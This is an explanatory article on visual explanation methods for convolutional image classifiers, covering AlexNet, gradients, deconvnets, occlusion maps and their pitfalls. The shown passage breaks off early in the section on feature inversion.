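# Visual explanations of convolutional image classifiers, from deconvnets to Grad-CAM

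## How convolutional classifiers work and what a visual explanation should show

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "leopard" or "cherry". A visual explanation is a picture, computed from the trained network, that shows either what some part of the network responds to or which parts of an image support the network's answer. Researchers published most of the basic methods for making these pictures between 2013 and 2017, after one network's success in an image-recognition contest.

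### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 150,000 for testing. Entrants usually reported the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the system's five highest-ranked labels.

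Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 contest with a design that became known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reported a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks; a single one reached 18.2%. AlexNet's ingredients were mostly old. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, trace them to Fukushima's Neocognitron, which already had local connections and feature maps, and to LeNet, a 1998 network for reading handwriting. They attribute the long delay before AlexNet largely to a shortage of labelled images and computing power.

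AlexNet has 60 million adjustable numbers, all set by training. Before AlexNet, most vision researchers designed the steps of a recognition system by hand, so they knew what each step was for. The Toronto group recalled in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a leading conference had once rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The complaint was partly justified, since training a network doesn't reveal what its parts do. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, writes that a network is difficult to interpret directly because its computation is long and hard to follow, and because its inputs are single pixels, which mean little on their own. A simpler statistical model might instead take a patient's age or heart rate. Any explanation of a trained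 network therefore has to come from extra analysis after training.

### One image on its way through AlexNet

The image enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. The first layer has 96 filters. A filter is a small block of learned weights, here 11 by 11 by 3. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. It then shifts the filter four pixels along (this step is the stride) and repeats the sum with the same weights, until it has covered the whole image. The sums form a grid. A function called the ReLU keeps the positive ones and sets the negative ones to zero, and the resulting grid is a feature map, or channel. Each filter produces one feature map, and each value in it is the activation of one unit:

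$$A^k_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{h,w,u} \theta^k_{h,w,u}\; x_{ri+h,\,rj+w,\,u}\Big)$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $\theta^k$ and $b_k$ are the filter's weights and bias, $r$ is the stride, and $x$ is the input. The indices $h$ and $w$ run over the filter's height and width, and $u$ over the input's channels.

A 3 by 3 filter might have weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right, with no bias. The weighted sum is 30 on a patch whose left column is dark (value 0) and whose right column is bright (value 10), and 0 on an evenly bright patch. If the dark and bright columns are swapped, the sum is −30, which the ReLU turns into 0. The feature map is therefore high wherever the image changes from dark to bright from left to right, and zero or close to it elsewhere.

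Max pooling then shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each small region. AlexNet pools over regions of 3 by 3 cells and moves two cells between regions, which reduces a map of 55 by 55 cells to 27 by 27. The exact place of a strong activation now matters a little less. The second layer applies its own filters to the pooled maps just as the first layer applied its filters to the colour channels, so its units respond to combinations of the patterns below. AlexNet has five such convolutional layers, with pooling after layers 1, 2 and 5. (It also rescales activations after the first two layers, a detail without consequence here.)

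| Convolutional layer | Filters | Filter height and width | Cells in each feature map, before pooling | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 11 × 11 | 55 × 55 | 11 × 11 |
| 2 | 256 | 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 | 51 × 51 |
| 3 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 99 × 99 |
| 4 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 131 × 131 |
| 5 | 256 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 163 × 163 |

The receptive field of a unit is the patch of the original image that can affect it. For a first-layer unit this is the 11 by 11 patch under the filter. Neighbouring first-layer cells lie 4 pixels apart, and a pooled cell draws on three of them in each direction, so its receptive field is 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide. Neighbouring pooled cells lie 8 pixels apart, and a second-layer filter spans five of them in each direction, so a second-layer unit's receptive field is 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels wide. By layer 5 the receptive field is 163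 pixels wide, almost three quarters of the image's width, and neighbouring cells lie 16 pixels apart. As receptive fields widen, the patterns that units respond to become more abstract. Hadji and Wildes summarise the common picture, in which early layers respond to edges, later ones to parts of objects, and the last ones to whole objects.

After the final pooling, 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells remain, or 9,216 values. The last three layers are fully connected, which means that every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before. Two of them have 4,096 units each. The last has 1,000, one for each class, and its outputs are the class scores, also called logits. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

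$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_d \exp S_d}$$

Suppose there are three classes, with scores of 5 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 1 for "ball". The softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.72. If the cat score drops to 2 while the dog score stays at 5, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.94, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for using the score $S_c$ instead of the probability, and most later methods do the same.

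### Why position survives in some layers

Each cell in a convolutional feature map depends on a known patch of the image. For example, the cell at row 3, column 10 of a layer-5 map depends on a patch towards the upper right. If a dog in the photograph moves 16 pixels to the right, the activations it causes move about one cell to the right. One can therefore enlarge the map and lay it over the photograph.

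A unit in the first fully connected layer has 9,216 weights, one for every cell of every map, and combines all the cells into a single number that has no row or column. The order of the layer's 4,096 units is also arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their weights would not change the class scores. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) observes that convolutional units can locate objects even though nobody trained the network on locations, and that this ability is lost when fully connected layers do the classification. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the last convolutional layers should offer the best compromise between abstract content and spatial detail. Both papers build their localization maps from these last layers.

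The fully connected layers still encode some information about position, but without a spatial grid it can't be read off directly. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from AlexNet's activations, and it recovered the rough positions of objects even from these layers.

### Gradients and backpropagation

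Many of the methods rely on gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to the image contains one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the score changes when that value rises slightly and all the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all these rates in a single pass from the output back to the input. It uses the chain rule of calculus, multiplying the rates of the steps along each path from a pixel value to the score and then adding the products from all the paths.

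A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show this. Let

$$a_1 = \max(0,\,3x_1 - x_2), \qquad a_2 = \max(0,\,x_1 - 2x_2), \qquad S = 2a_1 + 5a_2$$

and set both inputs to 1. Then $a_1 = 2$, $a_2 = 0$ because the ReLU has cut off a value of −1, and $S = 4$. Going backwards, $S$ changes at a rate of 2 with $a_1$ and 5 with $a_2$. The second unit is off, so its ReLU blocks the signal and the 5 never reaches the inputs. What remains is $\partial S/\partial x_1 = 2 \times 3 = 6$ and $\partial S/\partial x_2 = 2 \times (-1) = -2$. Raising $x_1$ to 1.01 does lift the score by 0.06.

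The gradient gives accurate predictions only for small changes. If $x_1$ rises from 1 to 4, the gradient predicts a score of 22, but the true score is 32 because the second unit switches on along the way. The gradient does not capture what a unit would contribute if a larger change switched it on, and this limitation affects every method that uses gradients.

Simonyan and colleagues set out the simple backward rule for each component of a convolutional network. A convolution passes the signal back through the same filter, flipped. A ReLU passes the signal back where its input was positive in the forward pass and blocks it elsewhere. Max pooling sends the signal to the cell that held the largest value. Training uses backpropagation to find how the network's error depends on each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Explanation methods keep the weights fixed and compute how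 an output depends on the pixels or on the activations $A^k_{ij}$ of an intermediate layer.

### What researchers could see in 2012

AlexNet's first-layer filters can be viewed without any special method. Each filter holds three weights at each position, just as a colour image holds three values at each pixel, so anyone can print it as a small colour patch. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 and found stripes of various widths and orientations, along with blobs of colour. A second-layer filter is a block of 5 by 5 by 48, because the network ran on two graphics processors and each second-layer filter took in only the 48 maps on its own processor. Those 48 channels can't be printed as colours, and the weights in any case multiply feature maps instead of pixels. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) argued that without an understanding of the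 layers above the first, researchers could design better networks only by trial and error.

There was one earlier remedy. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed activation maximisation, which looks for the image of a given overall strength $\rho$ that drives a chosen unit $i$ in layer $j$ as high as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

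They started from random pixels, computed the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, took a small step along it, rescaled the image and repeated. Nine different random starts mostly ended in roughly the same pattern. Unlike AlexNet, however, the networks were deep belief nets and autoencoders, trained on handwritten digits and 12-by-12 patches of natural images rather than whole photographs. Zeiler and Fergus objected that the method needs a careful starting point and gives no information about a unit's invariances, the different inputs that excite it equally.

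### Three questions for a picture to answer

The methods that followed answer different questions, and a picture made for one of them can mislead a reader who has another in mind.

Activation maximisation generates an artificial image to show what excites a unit. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet instead projects one activation back through the layers to pixels, showing the structure in a real photograph that excited the unit.

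Feature inversion shows what information a layer keeps by searching for an image that would produce all of the layer's activations. If the reconstruction has the right colours, the layer kept information about colour. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a reconstruction does not show how much each piece of information matters. A layer may well preserve the blue of the sky behind a dog even when the dog score barely depends on it.

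A saliency map shows which regions of an image support a given class score. It is the same size as the image and gives each pixel or region a value for its importance to an output. The map depends on the class as well as on the photograph, since the region that supports "dog" need not support "ball". Gradient maps are saliency maps, as are the maps produced by class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM.

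### What to ask of a map

Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate their requirements for a good map with a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, where a reader can check them by eye. They argue that the map should be class-discriminative, meaning that the map for "tiger cat" should mark the cat and the map for "boxer" should mark the dog. It should also be detailed enough to show the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat from other cats.

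Faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model's output depends on, is harder to check. The usual test is to remove the highlighted pixels and measure how far the score falls. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, warn that a sharp map can be unfaithful and that a faithful map can expose an unwanted shortcut. If a network recognises dogs by their leashes, for example, a faithful map marks the leash and fails when scored against a box drawn around the dog. Agreement with human-drawn boxes is evidence about localisation, but it is evidence about faithfulness only if the network uses the object.

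The remaining test is whether a map is useful to people, which only experiments with people can settle. Selvaraju and colleagues asked whether untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by looking at the maps. A map could pass this test and fail the others, or the reverse. Researchers have also not agreed on common procedures. The 57 papers that Eshghi and colleagues reviewed often used different protocols to measure faithfulness, localisation and human trust, so their results can rarely be compared directly.

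### The main papers, 2013 to 2017

- November 2013: Zeiler and Fergus project single activations back to pixels with the deconvnet, and cover parts of an image to see how the output changes.
- December 2013: Simonyan and colleagues turn the gradient of a class score into a saliency map.
- 2014: Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstruct images from a layer's features by optimisation.
- December 2014: Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduce guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that gives cleaner pictures.
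- June 2015: Dosovitskiy and Brox train a network to do the reconstruction in one pass.
- December 2015: Zhou and colleagues introduce CAM, which weights the last feature maps by the classifier's own weights for a class.
- October 2016: Selvaraju and colleagues introduce Grad-CAM, which takes the weights from gradients and so works without changes to the network.
- 2017: Sundararajan and colleagues add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one; Bau judges the result, integrated gradients, to be probably the most widespread of the gradient-based methods.
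- 2017: Smilkov and colleagues average the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, a method they call SmoothGrad.

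## Deconvnets and occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet to trace activations in a convolutional network back to the pixels, and an occlusion test to measure how altering pixels in the input changes the output.

### Projecting one activation back to pixels

Zeiler, Fergus and their colleagues had first proposed deconvnets as a way of learning features from unlabelled images. Zeiler and Fergus now used one purely as a probe, with filters taken from a network that had already finished training. The procedure has six steps:

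1. Run the photograph through the network. In each max-pooling layer, record which cell of every region held the largest value. Each record is a switch.
2. Pick one activation in the layer of interest and set every other activation in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back in the cell that its switch recorded, with zeros in the rest of the region.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
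5. Filter: multiply each value by the weights of the filter that produced it, and add the products to the cells that the filter had covered in the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the signal reaches the pixels. Layers without pooling skip step 3.

Take a 2 by 2 filter $\theta$ and a layer below it with the values $X$:

$$\theta = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

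The filter fits over $X$ in four places. Its weighted sums are 3 and 5 in the top row and −2 and 0 in the bottom row, and the ReLU turns the −2 into 0. Max pooling over this 2 by 2 region keeps the 5, and the switch points to the top right. On the way back, unpooling restores the 5 to that cell, rectification changes nothing, and the filter spreads the 5 over the patch it came from:

$$5 \;\rightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix} 5 & -5 \\ 0 & 10 \end{bmatrix}$$

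The last block covers the top right corner of the layer below. In code, flipping the filter vertically and horizontally and sliding it over the unpooled map gives the same result. If there are more layers below, the next rectification removes the −5.

The projection differs from the original patch, which held 1 and 0 in its top row and 2 and 2 in its bottom row. The 2 at the lower left is missing because the filter's weight there is zero. The weaker activation of 3 does not affect the projection because pooling discarded it. The backward steps never use the values in $X$ directly and depend on the photograph only through the size of the chosen activation and the switches.

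Zeiler and Fergus chose the rectification in step 4 because feature maps never contain negative values in the forward pass, and they wanted none in the reconstruction. They also tried blocking the signal wherever the forward ReLU had blocked it, but the pictures were much less clear. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal in this second way, and the deconvnet is otherwise close to computing the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels.

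### Why the picture depends on the photograph

Suppose that in another photograph the same unit has the same pooled value of 5, but the largest value sat at the bottom left of the region. Unpooling now gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

and the filter's pattern lands one row lower and one column further left. AlexNet's first pooling layer alone records 27 × 27 × 96 switches, almost 70,000. Together they fix where each edge and corner goes, so the projection looks like a small piece of the photograph that supplied them. A deconvnet picture therefore shows what excited a unit in one photograph, and the same unit yields a different picture for the next one.

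Springenberg and colleagues had trained a network with no max pooling, so they could test the deconvnet without switches. With no photograph, it produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognisable structure for higher ones. Their explanation is that a unit high in the network responds equally well to many different arrangements of pixels, so there is no single pattern to draw without a photograph. The picture can also depend too much on the photograph. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that in deep layers the picture hardly changes when one selects a different unit for the same photograph.

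Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged another limit, which is that the method projects one activation at a time, whereas the next layer responds to all of them together.

### What the feature maps responded to

Since one photograph reveals little about a feature map in general, Zeiler and Fergus found the map's nine strongest activations across the ImageNet validation photographs and projected each one separately. They printed the nine projections next to the corresponding image patches. Whatever all nine have in common may be what the map detects, and the map responds strongly despite their differences.

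The maps in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to printed text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with maps that responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs. Maps in layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

One layer-5 feature map shows what the projections add to the patches. Its nine patches seemed to have nothing in common, because each had a different object in the foreground. The projections showed only the grass behind the objects. A researcher with only the patches would probably have looked for the common factor in the foreground.

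This evidence covers only the strongest activations. A layer-5 map has 13 by 13 cells, so it takes more than eight million values over 50,000 validation photographs, and the figure shows nine of them. A map whose nine strongest activations all come from dogs' faces may still respond moderately to many other things. Zeiler and Fergus also interpreted the pictures by eye and did not count how often a description held. They separately measured how tolerance to variation grows with depth by shifting, enlarging and rotating five photographs. Small changes altered the layer-1 features drastically and the layer-7 features much less.

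Zeiler and Fergus also projected each map's strongest activation at eight points during training, between the first and the 64th epoch. (An epoch is one pass through all the training photographs.) The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper ones took shape only after 40 to 50. They concluded that such a network has to be trained until it has fully converged. Theirs ran for 70 epochs, which took about 12 days on a single graphics processor. Some maps' projections changed abruptly from one point to the next because a different photograph had come to produce the strongest activation, so an abrupt change doesn't necessarily mean that the filter itself changed abruptly.

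### Redesigning AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus next used the pictures to look for faults in AlexNet. The first-layer filters mixed very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing, false patterns that arise when a system samples an image too sparsely.

The cause was AlexNet's stride of 4. If a photograph has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a filter applied every 4 pixels moves forward four fifths of a cycle at each step, which gives the same readings as moving back one fifth. The readings repeat only every 5 steps, or 20 pixels, so the feature map contains broad stripes that are not in the photograph. A stride of 2 gives two and a half readings per cycle, enough to represent the stripes correctly.

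Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. Each first-layer map grew from 55 by 55 cells to 110 by 110. The new filters were more distinctive, and the aliasing disappeared from the second-layer pictures. Errors on the validation photographs fell as well:

| Single network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as Zeiler and Fergus reproduced it | 40.5% | 18.1% |
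| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned network with more maps in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

This is a rare case in which looking at features led to a better classifier, but the diagnosis may not account for the whole 1.6-point gain. The redesigned network also used a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections between maps in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had left some out to run on two processors. Zeiler and Fergus reported no run that separates the effects of these changes. The further gain in the last row came from their experiments with layer sizes, not from the pictures.

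When Zeiler and Fergus inspected the first layer during training, they also found that a few filters grew until they dominated the rest. They solved this by scaling down any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1.

Zeiler and Fergus averaged six networks and reached a top-5 test error of 14.8%, compared with 16.4% for five AlexNets trained on the same photographs. They noted that this was much higher than the 11.7% achieved by the 2013 contest's winner, an entry Zeiler had submitted under the name Clarifai.

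### Covering parts of the photograph

A network that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to the dog or to the lawn and the lead around it. To find out which, Zeiler and Fergus placed a grey square over one part of the photograph, ran the network again and noted the probability of the correct class. They then moved the square and repeated the measurement until they had covered every part. With $x$ for the photograph and $x^{(p)}$ for the copy with the square at position $p$, the importance of that position for class $c$ is the drop

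$$D_c(p) = P_c(x) - P_c\big(x^{(p)}\big)$$

Zeiler and Fergus plotted the remaining probability, $P_c(x^{(p)})$, so low values in their maps mark the important regions. For every position they also recorded the most probable label and the total activation of the layer-5 feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They published three examples.

The first is a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The strongest layer-5 map responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In this image, the strongest map and the classification both depended on the dog's face.

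In a photograph labelled "car wheel", however, the strongest layer-5 map responded to text on the car. Covering the text reduced that map's activation, but the probability of "car wheel" was most sensitive to the wheel.

The third photograph, labelled "Afghan hound", contains people as well as the dog. The strongest layer-5 map responded to the faces, but the probability of "Afghan hound" fell when the square covered the dog. Someone who saw only the deconvnet picture for that map would have concluded that the network recognised the hound by human faces.

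A strong activation can have little influence on a particular class. In a simplified network where each map feeds directly into the class score, a face map with an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 1 to the score for "Afghan hound", while a fur map with an activation of 4 and a weight of 2 contributes 8. The deconvnet explains a single unit rather than the network's decision, which depends on many feature maps.

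Zeiler and Fergus concluded from these maps that the network locates the object rather than relying only on its surroundings. Three photographs can show that this happens, but not how often. They also used the test to check the deconvnet. When the square covered the structure that appeared in a projection, the activation in the corresponding feature map fell steeply. This confirms that the projections point to the right place in the photograph, but it is weaker evidence about the details of the pattern, because a grey square removes everything beneath it.

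Because the test uses softmax probabilities, covering a cat with a square can raise the probability of "dog" even if the score for "dog" doesn't change. The map then marks the cat as evidence against "dog". Plotting the drop in the score $S_c$ avoids this.

### Measuring what a unit responds to

The same test works on a single unit inside the network. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used it in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* to measure how much of a unit's calculated receptive field affects its activation in practice.

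For each unit they chose the photographs with the highest activations from a set of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each photograph, every copy with a small square of random pixels in a different place, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. Finally they centred the resulting maps on the unit's position and averaged them. For a network with AlexNet's design, trained on ImageNet, the widths in pixels were as follows:

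| Layer | Calculated width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| 1, after pooling | 19 | 17.9 |
| 2, after pooling | 67 | 36.7 |
| 3 | 99 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 131 | 60.4 |
| 5, after pooling | 195 | 70.3 |

In the last row, a unit could in principle respond to almost the whole image, but its activation depended mainly on a patch about a third as wide. This supports treating a cell in a late feature map as information about a limited part of the image.

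Zhou and colleagues then cut out the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly and asked online workers to name what those regions had in common. Workers also marked the regions that didn't fit the name. For around 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the regions fitted; for the rest, fewer did. The named themes ran from simple elements and colours in the early layers to objects and scenes in the later ones. This agrees with the sequence that Zeiler and Fergus had described from nine pictures per map, but is based on more pictures and on the judgement of people with no stake in the result.

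### Do two dogs' eyes have the same effect?

Nobody tells a convolutional network that the left eye of one dog corresponds to the left eye of another. Zeiler and Fergus asked whether it learns something equivalent. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each, for example every left eye. For photograph $i$ and layer $l$ they computed how the features changed,

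$$\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$$

where $x_i^l$ holds the layer's features for the original photograph and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ those for the masked one. They then compared the signs of these changes between every two dogs:

$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}\big(\operatorname{sign}(\epsilon_i^l),\, \operatorname{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big)$$

The Hamming distance $\mathcal{H}$ counts the positions at which two lists differ. If masking the left eye changes three features by 2, −1 and 0.5 in one dog and by 1, −3 and −0.2 in another, the signs differ only for the third feature and the distance is 1. A low value means that hiding the part had a similar effect on both dogs. The published figures are mean sign changes, with lower values for closer correspondence:

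| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random place | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, masking an eye had a clearly more consistent effect than masking a random place, and masking the nose fell in between. In layer 7, the four values were nearly equal, perhaps because the upper layers are separating the breeds, as Zeiler and Fergus suggested.

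The layer-5 result is suggestive, but five dogs make only ten pairs. Position may also explain part of the result. The eyes of dogs facing the camera tend to be in similar places in the frame, and layer-5 features keep their positions, so masks over the eyes would affect similar cells even if the network had learned nothing about eyes. A fair comparison would mask some other fixed place in all five photographs, but Zeiler and Fergus reported no such control. The 2014 conference version of the paper omits the experiment.

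### What an occlusion map costs

Each position of the square requires another run of the network. For an image $W$ pixels wide, a mask $m$ pixels wide and a stride of $s$ pixels, the number of runs is

$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{W - m}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2$$

Moving a 35 by 35 mask over a 224 by 224 image 7 pixels at a time gives (224 − 35)/7 + 1 = 28 positions in each direction, so occlusion needs 28 × 28 = 784 forward passes, plus one for the uncovered image. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number. As Selvaraju and colleagues point out, Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its maps often look similar to occlusion maps.

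Although it takes 784 passes, the occlusion test has two advantages. Each pass returns the probabilities of all 1,000 classes, so the same passes produce a map for every class. The test also needs no access to the weights, gradients or feature maps, so it works on any classifier that accepts an image. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) classes it among the methods that treat the network as a black box. Because it measures the network's behaviour directly, researchers have also used it as a standard for judging other maps. However, it measures the response to a mask of a particular size and colour.

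### Mask size

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, used two artificial images to test the effect of mask size. Each image showed a tennis ball on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels. One ball was 19 pixels wide and the other 84. They ran the occlusion test with masks of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels.

For the large ball, the three smallest masks produced blank maps. Wherever the mask was placed, enough of the ball remained visible for the network to recognise it, so the probability did not fall much. A reader might wrongly conclude from these maps that the network was not using the ball. For the small ball, the marked region grew with the mask until it was much larger than the ball, because a 53-pixel mask touches a 19-pixel ball from 71 positions along each axis. A mask about the size of the object avoids both errors, but choosing one requires knowing the object's size beforehand,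 and no single size suits both a beetle and a bus in the same photograph.

Even tiny changes in mask size can matter when someone uses the map to locate an object. Bansal and colleagues changed the size of a 53-pixel mask by one pixel in either direction on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. The maps looked almost identical, but the error in the object locations derived from them had a standard deviation of about 10% of its mean for two standard networks.

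### Fill colour

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so a region can be "removed" only by replacing it. A plain grey square adds a uniform surface and four straight edges, and convolutional networks are sensitive to edges. In Grün and colleagues' experiments, the colour of the square affected which regions appeared important. Their software lets the user choose a colour or fill the square with random pixels, as Zhou and colleagues had done, to reduce the risk of accidentally adding a feature.

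*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly a fill can mislead a network. Jain and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked out some of the tiles, and gave the photographs to a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. With half the tiles black, its answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which tiles were black. The labels changed quickly even when the least relevant tiles were hidden first, so the main cause must have been that the network was classifying the pattern of black squares, not that it had lost evidence.

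An ordinary occlusion map uses a single square, and a 35 by 35 mask hides only 2.4% of a 224 by 224 image, so the distortion is probably much smaller than with dozens of scattered tiles. It should be worst for classes that resemble the mask, such as "crossword puzzle", and for objects smaller than the mask.

Jain and colleagues found two remedies. The first is to train the network on photographs with randomly blacked-out tiles, after which hiding tiles changed its predictions far less often. This produces a different network, so it does not help someone who has to explain the existing one. The second is to use a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of separate tiles, and leave the hidden tiles out of the set. The transformer often kept its original prediction with large parts of the photograph missing. When its prediction did change, the new label was usually related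 to the old one.

A gentler mask can also reduce the problem. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026), a study of the brain's primary visual cortex, replaces the square with a soft spot:

$$I_{\text{occ}} = (1 - G)\, I + G\, \bar{I}$$

Here $I$ is the image, $\bar{I}$ is the mean brightness around the spot, and $G$ falls smoothly from 1 at the centre to nearly 0 at the rim, so the spot has no sharp border that could activate an edge detector. However, a fill so close to the original may remove too little. For example, covering part of a lawn with its average green leaves most of the evidence for "lawn" in place.

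### Redundant evidence

Occlusion can miss important regions when a photograph contains more than enough evidence for a class, and a better mask does not fix this. Suppose two dogs sit side by side, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 when at least one is visible and 0.05 when both are covered. A square over either dog alone leaves the probability at 0.90, so the occlusion map is blank even though the prediction depends on the dogs.

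The opposite error occurs when the network needs two things together. If it recognises a bicycle only when both wheels are visible, covering either wheel reduces the probability from 0.90 to 0.05, a drop of 0.85. The drops for the two wheels add up to 1.70, almost twice the effect of covering both.

Both errors arise because the test compares the full photograph only with versions that lack one region. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define a value function $v(S)$ as the network's output when only the regions in the set $S$ are present. The occlusion test computes $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$ for each region $i$, where $N$ is the set of all regions. Shapley values, a measure from game theory, instead average the effect of adding a region over every order in which the regions could be added. Each dog adds 0.85 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second,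 so each has a Shapley value of 0.425. Shapley values are difficult to compute because even twenty regions have more than a million combinations.

Searching for a region that is sufficient by itself does not solve the problem either. In a test from *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), an image contains two patches that contribute equally, either of which is enough to produce the same output. A good map should mark both, but Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a region whose presence preserves the output, usually marked only one.

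In their study of scene recognition, Zhou and colleagues had used a method that needs fewer runs than testing all combinations. They divided a photograph into segments and repeatedly removed the one whose loss reduced the class score least, until the network no longer classified the photograph correctly. With 50 segments this takes at most 1,275 runs. When they used the outlines of labelled objects as segments, the last version that the network still recognised as a bedroom contained the bed in 87% of cases, and for art galleries it contained paintings in 81%. Successive removal can detect redundant evidence, because once one of the two dogs has been removed, the other becomes indispensable and stays. But the final picture contains only that dog, and which of the two remains may depend on a very small difference in the score.

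## Reconstructing the image from a layer's features

Feature inversion looks for an image that would produce all of a layer's activations, whereas the deconvnet projects one activation at a time. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, were the first to apply feature inversion to a network like AlexNet.

A layer's code for an image is the list of activations the image produces in that layer. Inversion in the strict sense uses only this code, while the deconvnet also needs the switches from the pooling layers below. An inversion from AlexNet's last layer must recover more than 150,000 pixel values from only 1,000 class scores. If the result has a red object in its upper left corner, the object's color and position must come from the scores or from a general assumption about what images look like.

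### The search for a matching image

Write $\Phi(x)$ for the code of an image $x$ and $\Phi_0$ for the code to invert. Mahendran and Vedaldi look for the image that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$E(x) = \frac{\|\Phi(\sigma x) - \Phi_0\|_2^2}{\|\Phi_0\|_2^2} + \lambda_\alpha \sum_{p} |x_p|^\alpha + \lambda_V \sum_{i,j} \Big( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{ij})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{ij})^2 \Big)^{\beta/2}$$

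The first term is the distance between the candidate's code and the target, relative to the size of the target. It is zero for a perfect match. The constant $\sigma$ only scales the candidate to the usual range of pixel values.

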